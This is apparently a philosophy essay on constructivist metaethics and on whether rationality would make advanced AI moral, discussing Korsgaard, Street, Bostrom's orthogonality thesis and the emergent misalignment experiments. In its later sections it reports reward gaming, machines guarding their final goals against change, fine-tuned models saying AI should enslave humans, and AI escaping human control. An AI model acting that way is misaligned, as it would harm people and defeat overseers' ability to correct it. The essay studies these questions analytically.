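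Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, argues that constructivists can explain how we disagree with Caligula as well as oppose him, especially if they accept a theory of language called non-indexical contextualism. On this theory, "suffering is good" means the same thing when Caligula says it as when we do, but whether it is true depends on the speaker's values. When we deny it, we therefore contradict him rather than just report a different taste. The theory does not, however, give either side a way to win the argument.

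Derek Parfit's example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is about prudence. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about time or about who will suffer, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony. If he is right, some reasons do not depend on what an agent values, and Street's view is false. (Nick Bostrom later used the case in an argument about the goals of intelligent machines.)

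Street replied in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). According to Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two versions of the man. In one, his preferences change at midnight, and he then regrets having scheduled the operation. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are effectively at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. He looks more like several people with opposed interests than one person with a foolish preference.

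In the other version he does not mind on the Tuesday either, so it is doubtful that he is in agony. Street had argued in 2006 that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it is unreflectively inclined to get rid of it. After taking certain drugs, some patients report that they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. It would be odd to insist that the sensation still gives them a reason to stop it.

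Neither reply applies to a harder version of the case, in which the man screams for the pain to stop during the operation but never regrets his choice, even then. His preferences are stable, and he really suffers. Street can say that he is consistent and very unlike us, but she must also say that on Monday he has no reason to choose the milder operation. Many people will find that harder to believe than any premise in her argument.

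### Too many reasons, or none

In *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, Levy notes a familiar complaint that constructivism gives us too many reasons and too few. It gives Caligula a reason to torture, and a passer-by who doesn't care about a drowning child may have no reason to save her, even if he would lose nothing by doing so.

Street replies that we should imagine such people in more detail. One example is an anorexic who values a trim figure above staying alive. Almost any real person with anorexia has deeper values that conflict with starving herself, so Street can say that she is badly mistaken about her reasons. Only someone with no such values, and no false beliefs about the facts, would have reason to starve, and Street would tell her to do "whatever floats your boat". This makes the view much easier to accept when applied to actual human beings, but it does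 not change its conclusion about Caligula. Anyone who is certain that agony gives everybody a reason to prevent it will think that conclusion refutes the view. Street can respond by asking where that certainty came from, which leads back to the Darwinian dilemma.

Levy's own objection concerns people less coherent than Caligula. Suppose Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili, which contains nuts that would kill her, and also conclusive reason to live a long life. Street says that the deeper value takes priority, where depth depends on how strongly Beth holds the value and how central it is to her other values. In Levy's case, neither value is deeper. Someone judges that she ought to order the soup and not the salad, and also that she ought to order the salad and not the soup. On Street's account, someone who contradicts herself this openly is not really making either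 judgment, so neither gives her a reason. Levy objects that she surely has *some* reason to order the soup, since it is tasty, filling and cheap.

Street might appeal to another judgment that you hold coherently, that you ought to have lunch. But soup isn't necessary for lunch, since the salad would do, and her rule covers only necessary means. If she extends it to sufficient means, it absurdly implies that you have a reason to kill yourself, since that would also end your hunger. Perhaps you do have a tiny reason, vastly outweighed by your others. Levy replies that many people judge that they have *no* reason to kill themselves, and this may be among their deepest convictions. Street could make an exception for cases where the agent denies having a reason. But Levy thinks she would then have to make the same exception for necessary means, and the traveller would have no reason to fly if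 she denied having one.

Few people are this confused about lunch, and Street could perhaps accept that those who are have no reason to order anything until they resolve the confusion. The difficulty about means is more serious because it also affects Ann's calculator. Most of what we have reason to do is helpful but not necessary, so Street needs a rule that covers helpful means without producing absurd reasons.

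### Whether contingent values can have authority

Kantians also worry that if my concern for others depends on values I might not have had, I could easily dismiss it. In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012), Street compares our relationship with morality to love. If I had grown up in another town, I would probably have married someone else. Knowing this doesn't make me love my wife less, or think I could swap her for the person I would have met. The comparison shows that a commitment can survive the knowledge that it is contingent. But most of us think someone who stops caring about cruelty has made an error, which we don't usually think about someone who falls out of love.

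Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, connects authority with planning. A settled policy of giving weight to honesty, for example, shapes a person's other plans and connects her actions over many years. Acting on that policy expresses her own standpoint in a way that acting on a passing craving does not, even if she doesn't believe that every rational agent would adopt the same policy. This explains well how a contingent value can have more authority than a whim, but a settled policy of cruelty would have the same authority for a well-organised Caligula.

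James Lenman and Driver try to derive more shared morality from Humean premises. Lenman starts with people who already want to live together on terms they can justify to one another. They try to work their different moral sensibilities into rules that the whole community can accept. An individual can then be wrong about what morality requires even if her own values are perfectly coherent. However, the rules bind only people who want to share terms with others, so they don't bind Caligula, who has no such desire.

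Driver thinks Hume himself believed in norms that are universal among human beings. On her view, certain reasons follow from the point of view of any social being who evaluates things. These reasons are contingent, because there might have been no such beings. But they do not depend on anyone's personal quirks, so she denies that they are objectionably arbitrary. Her account goes well beyond Street's formal rules and could plausibly cover almost every human being, though it would be less likely to cover a creature that had never needed the company or approval of others.

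### Attachment and loss

In 2016 Street suggested that agents may have more in common than she had previously allowed. She claimed that one judgment about practical reasons, constructivism itself, is true from every standpoint. Guardo argues that this claim is inconsistent with her constructivism about reasons for belief, and in any case the judgment would not determine how Caligula should treat anyone.

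Street made a more ambitious proposal in "Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss". Every agent values something, and in a changing world it can lose whatever it values. Human beings eventually lose everyone and everything they love. Street suggests that every agent therefore faces the problem of how to live with attachment and loss, because it is an agent. An ethics of compassion may be the answer, since someone who identifies less with her own concerns is less vulnerable to loss and more able to care about others who face it too.

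If this is right, Caligula has a reason to become compassionate that comes from his own predicament. That would bring Street surprisingly close to Korsgaard's conclusion, though Street starts from our vulnerability rather than our capacity for rational choice. But agents could deal with loss in other ways. A Stoic might care less about everything, a ruthless person might guard what he has more fiercely, and Caligula might look for new victims. An agent could also pursue goals and register failure without anything like grief, and Street would have to show why loss is a problem for such an agent that compassion would solve.

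## Whether the Kantian argument applies to artificial agents

Korsgaard's argument is about anything that reflects on what to do, so if it works for people it should also work for machines that reflect. Someone who hopes that advanced AI will turn out to be moral could argue as follows:

1. A highly intelligent AI is a rational agent.
2. Every rational agent is committed to morality.
3. Rational agents recognise their commitments and act on them.
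4. So a highly intelligent AI will be moral.

The philosopher David Chalmers considered an argument like this in 2010, while discussing the possibility that AI systems will design ever more intelligent successors. If Kant was right that a fully rational being would be fully moral, and if rationality increases with intelligence, then an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion" with it. Chalmers doubted this for several reasons. A system might become more intelligent without becoming more rational. Kant may have meant a special sort of rationality that already includes morality and need not increase with intelligence. And intelligence could affect a system's values without making them more moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view, on which a system could value anything, however intelligent and rational it is, though he isn't certain. He also noted that if the Kantian view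 is right and intelligent systems can reject their predecessors' values as irrational, it will be harder for us to control what later systems value.

### Intelligence as skill in reaching goals

The best-known statement of the opposing view is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions, such as a system with an urgent desire to be unintelligent, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely or easy to build.

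Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean something more. Parfit, for example, thought it irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, but a man with that indifference could still be extremely good at getting what he wants. Similarly, an AI could plan superbly while lacking some faculty "constitutive of rationality proper". So Bostrom can accept everything Korsgaard says about rational agents. He denies only that a machine must be rational in her sense to be highly intelligent, and he thinks intelligence is the more useful concept for predicting what a powerful machine will do.

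Kant seems to have agreed with Bostrom about this. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) quotes a footnote in which Kant imagines a supremely rational being that works out how to get as much as possible of what it is inclined to want, and never suspects that there is a moral law. If we did not find that law within ourselves, Kant wrote, "no amount of subtle reasoning" would produce it. So someone who expects a morality explosion can't rely on Kant to show that clever enough means-ends reasoning leads to morality. Korsgaard is more helpful to them, because she thinks Kant made a mistake here.

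### Whether a planner needs reasons for its goals

Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, argues that taking the means to our ends cannot be the only thing reason requires of us. Most philosophers take this requirement for granted and argue only about whether there are others.

Suppose I decide to exercise for my health, and then stay on the sofa. I seem to have failed to do something that reason requires. But if my end is just whatever I want most at the moment, I haven't failed, because I now want to rest and staying on the sofa lets me do that. On this view I could never violate the requirement to take the means to my ends, so it wouldn't really be a requirement.

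Korsgaard (1999) makes a related point in *The Myth of Egoism*. Someone who mixes a martini with white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has made a factual mistake, but there is nothing wrong with her will. Korsgaard argues that if people could go wrong about means only in this way, the principle of taking the means to one's ends would merely describe how they behave. For the principle to be a requirement, people must will their ends and not just want them, so that they still have reason to pursue them when they would rather lie down. Korsgaard thinks ends can provide such reasons only if there are also principles about which ends to adopt. If she is right, the norm of taking means applies only to beings that can treat their ends as reasons, and any being subject to it is also subject to norms about which ends to adopt.

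This is the strongest Kantian answer to Bostrom, because it starts from the one kind of rationality he attributes to his machines, but it is controversial. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, points out that people can be clever in pursuing ends they do not endorse. A smoker who thinks she ought to quit may still efficiently plan a midnight trip across town for cigarettes. *Against All Reason?* questions whether there is an instrumental norm at all. Such a norm must be one that agents can reasonably be expected to follow and are able to violate, and the paper argues that no interpretation meets both conditions.

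But we don't have to settle this dispute to predict what an AI will do. A system could plan effectively without being subject to any norm. A chess program generates possible moves, predicts where each will lead, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. It does not have to regard winning as worthwhile or resist a temptation to do something else. If a bug makes it play badly, that is a malfunction by its engineers' standards. A paperclip maximizer would need a much richer model of the world, but it could choose among plans in the same way. It could outwit us even if, as Korsgaard could argue, it was not reasoning in the full sense.

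A Kantian might reply that chess is a special case because it has fixed rules and one clear aim. A system acting in the world for years would have to deal with goals that conflict or turn out to be vague, and perhaps no system could do this well unless it could ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about how intelligence works, and Korsgaard's argument about norms cannot establish it. Even a system that could ask the question might answer it by appealing to another of its goals.

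AI researchers also use the word "agent" for systems that do much less than Korsgaard's agents. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, describe agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions:

- representing the environment and the available behaviours
- having goals
- assigning expected values to behaviours
- choosing between them
- planning and self-monitoring
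- learning from outcomes that differ from what the system expected
- doing all of this more or less without outside control

A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and turns itself on when the floor gets dusty has several of these capacities. Chai and Railton list self-reflection and self-regulation by norms among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. They note that people currently set most AI agents' goals, while the systems work out sub-goals and plans. An AI could therefore be an agent in this sense and still resemble Korsgaard's dog, which wants food and goes and gets it. Chai and Railton think that general intelligence involves social intelligence and a capacity for ethical decision-making, but an agent could have that capacity without being committed to making ethical decisions well.

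None of this shows that machines could never be rational agents in Korsgaard's sense, and she can't rule them out just because people program them. She imagines waking up to find that a device in her brain will determine everything she thinks that day. Trying to predict what it will make her think would not help her decide what to do, so she would have to make up her mind as if she were free. An AI that deliberated would be in the same position. But Korsgaard accepts that we cannot know, even by introspection, whether our thoughts follow a rational order because of our own activity or because of some other cause. If we can't tell this about ourselves, we are unlikely to be able to tell it about an AI by reading the reasoning it writes out.

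### What a paperclip maximizer has reason to do

Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is a useful test for both kinds of constructivism. It would use humans as raw material without bearing them any ill will.

On Korsgaard's view, if the machine can step back from its goal and ask whether the goal gives it a reason, it is in the same position as a human agent. By her argument, it is then committed to valuing its own humanity (in her sense of the word) and ours, and has conclusive reason to leave us alone, however many paperclips it must forgo. It still might not do so, just as the Mafioso carries on with crime although Korsgaard thinks he has conclusive reason to give it up. Greater intelligence could help the machine discover its commitments, but only if it used that intelligence to examine them. If the machine cannot step back from its goal, it has no reasons in Korsgaard's sense, either to make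 paperclips or to spare people, and it will go on making paperclips.

On Street's view, a machine that takes only paperclips to be worth making is in Caligula's position. It has conclusive reason to turn us into paperclips, and it will probably try. Street might doubt that the machine takes anything to be worth making, since it may just compute which plan yields the most paperclips. In that case it has no reasons on her view, but it behaves the same way.

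The two views differ more over systems with mixed values. Suppose training gives an AI a deep concern for people and also an excessive enthusiasm for paperclips. Street can say that the AI has reason to restrain its enthusiasm, and that someone who pointed this out would be correcting a mistake by the AI's own standards. So on her view, the people who train an AI help determine what it has reason to do. On Korsgaard's view, they can't determine whether a reflective AI has reason to respect us, but they can still influence whether it respects us. On either view, a developer who wants a safe system has to worry about what the system values.

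### Whether an intelligent machine would change its goals

Writers on AI risk often argue that superintelligent AI is realistic and would escape our control, and that such an AI could have any goal (the orthogonality thesis), including one that would lead to our extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which serves a goal without examining it. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. If an AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances, Müller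 and Cannon see no reason why it could not also realise that killing everyone would be bad.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but doubts that it would often change them. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would need a standard for comparing the two goals. Its standard would still be the number of paperclips, and switching would usually mean fewer of them. It might switch if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it did. Bostrom gives the same reason for expecting AI systems to protect their final goals, although he allows that a system might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate.

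The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He concedes that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, and that it would fail if there were an objectively true morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to obey. He calls this combination of conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

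Korsgaard thinks agents can judge their goals by a standard that comes from the activity of choosing, rather than by the number of paperclips or by a moral fact independent of all agents. If every agent had to use that standard, reflection could lead a machine to give up its goal even if moral realism were false. So Häggström needs to reject Korsgaard's argument as well as the Tall Order. The egoist's objection gives him a good reason to do so, since a machine could apply general principles to its choices without accepting that anyone else has a claim on it.

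Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies to Müller and Cannon by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and not care about their conclusions. Dung also considers Railton's (2020) suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, systems that became generally intelligent would tend to become ethically sensitive too. Dung answers that if a machine's only final goal was to make paperclips, knowing what is right would not motivate it to act rightly. That is true of such a machine, but it doesn't settle Railton's suggestion, which was about which machines we are likely to get.

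Dung also criticises an argument from moral realism and internalism. In its strong form, internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. So if there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, it seems the superintelligence would be motivated to act on them. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

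Dung points out that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists can accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and never be moved by it, and say that he isn't making genuine moral judgments. They can say the same about a machine that outputs "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. So even if internalism is true, it doesn't rule out such a machine.

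Dung does not discuss constitutivism, but much of the reply applies to it too. If a constitutivist says that nothing counts as an agent unless it is committed to morality, a machine with no such commitment is still possible, though it would not count as an agent.

But although a dangerous machine could manage without making moral judgments, it would still have to act. If acting effectively required a commitment to morality, every dangerous machine would have that commitment, and we could not refuse to call it an agent. So Dung's reply works against constitutivists only if a system can plan and carry out its plans without being an agent in their sense. The chess program makes this plausible. Even if no system could do this, Korsgaard allows that agents can act against their commitments, so a machine with the commitment might still ignore it.

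### Ethical machines by definition and by design

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker 2018) defends something close to the conclusion Dung rejects. On Hooker's account, behaviour is action only if we can explain it by the agent's reasons as well as by its mechanism. A mosquito's bite isn't action, because it has only a biological explanation. But a household robot might leave the dishes unwashed and explain that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water. If it could routinely explain itself like this, we could reasonably treat it as an agent.

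Hooker adds that an agent's reasons must be coherent and that unethical reasons are incoherent. If I lie because it is convenient, I have to accept that convenience justifies lying for everyone. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and mine would not work. Hooker concludes that my reasoning contradicts itself and so can't explain what I did. On this view, all genuine actions are therefore ethical, and so is any truly autonomous machine.

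Most liars are not this confused, since they rely on other people being more honest than they are. Hooker says that if a robot destroys the furniture whenever its owner is away, the owner may lock it in a closet, because wrecking furniture is not an exercise of agency. This is sensible advice, but the robot does the same damage whether or not it is exercising agency, so Hooker's conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds. We would still need to know whether an intelligent machine will be autonomous in Hooker's sense, which its intelligence alone does not establish.

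Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, takes the opposite approach, arguing that AI systems cannot be moral agents of the kind Kant had in mind because they lack free will and their rules come from outside. But she thinks developers could still align them with Kant's ethics by having them check whether everyone could act on the principle behind a proposed action. Applying this test well requires noticing which features of a situation matter morally, which people do using practical judgment. Sanwoolu thinks that transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, can do an equivalent job. Her proposal might produce better-behaved systems, but only because developers chose to build them that way, so it gives us no reason to expect intelligence alone to make a system moral.

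### Evidence from trained models

Dung thinks the way developers train AI systems already gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify, and they can choose almost any reward. Systems trained to get a high score in a video game have sometimes become very skilled at collecting points in a pointless way, such as moving in circles indefinitely, instead of playing the game properly. But Dung admits that we don't know whether developers could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence with an equally wide range of rewards.

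An experiment on language models bears more directly on the question. In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. Insecure code alone therefore did not cause the effect, which seems to have depended on the assistant deceiving the user.

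In a follow-up the same year, Edward Turner and colleagues trained smaller models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour.

These results are evidence against the idea that capability keeps a model good. A small amount of training changed how the models treated people across many topics, yet they could still write fluent, sensible prose. The results also suggest that a model's values are linked, since training it to behave badly in one area made it behave badly in others. That is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is about how goals relate to intelligence.

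A Kantian may deny that any of this tests Korsgaard's claim. The models may have been producing the kind of text that a malicious character would write, without endorsing any end. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to the same questions about 80% of the time, so it doesn't seem to have had a settled view of what to do. And Korsgaard's claim is about what agents are committed to, so finding people or AI models that behave badly doesn't refute it.

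These are fair replies, but they make her claim less useful for predicting what AI systems will do. A better test might be to train several highly capable models towards different values, let each reflect at length on its goals, and see whether they come to agree. Even then, they might agree only because they had all learned from the same human writing.
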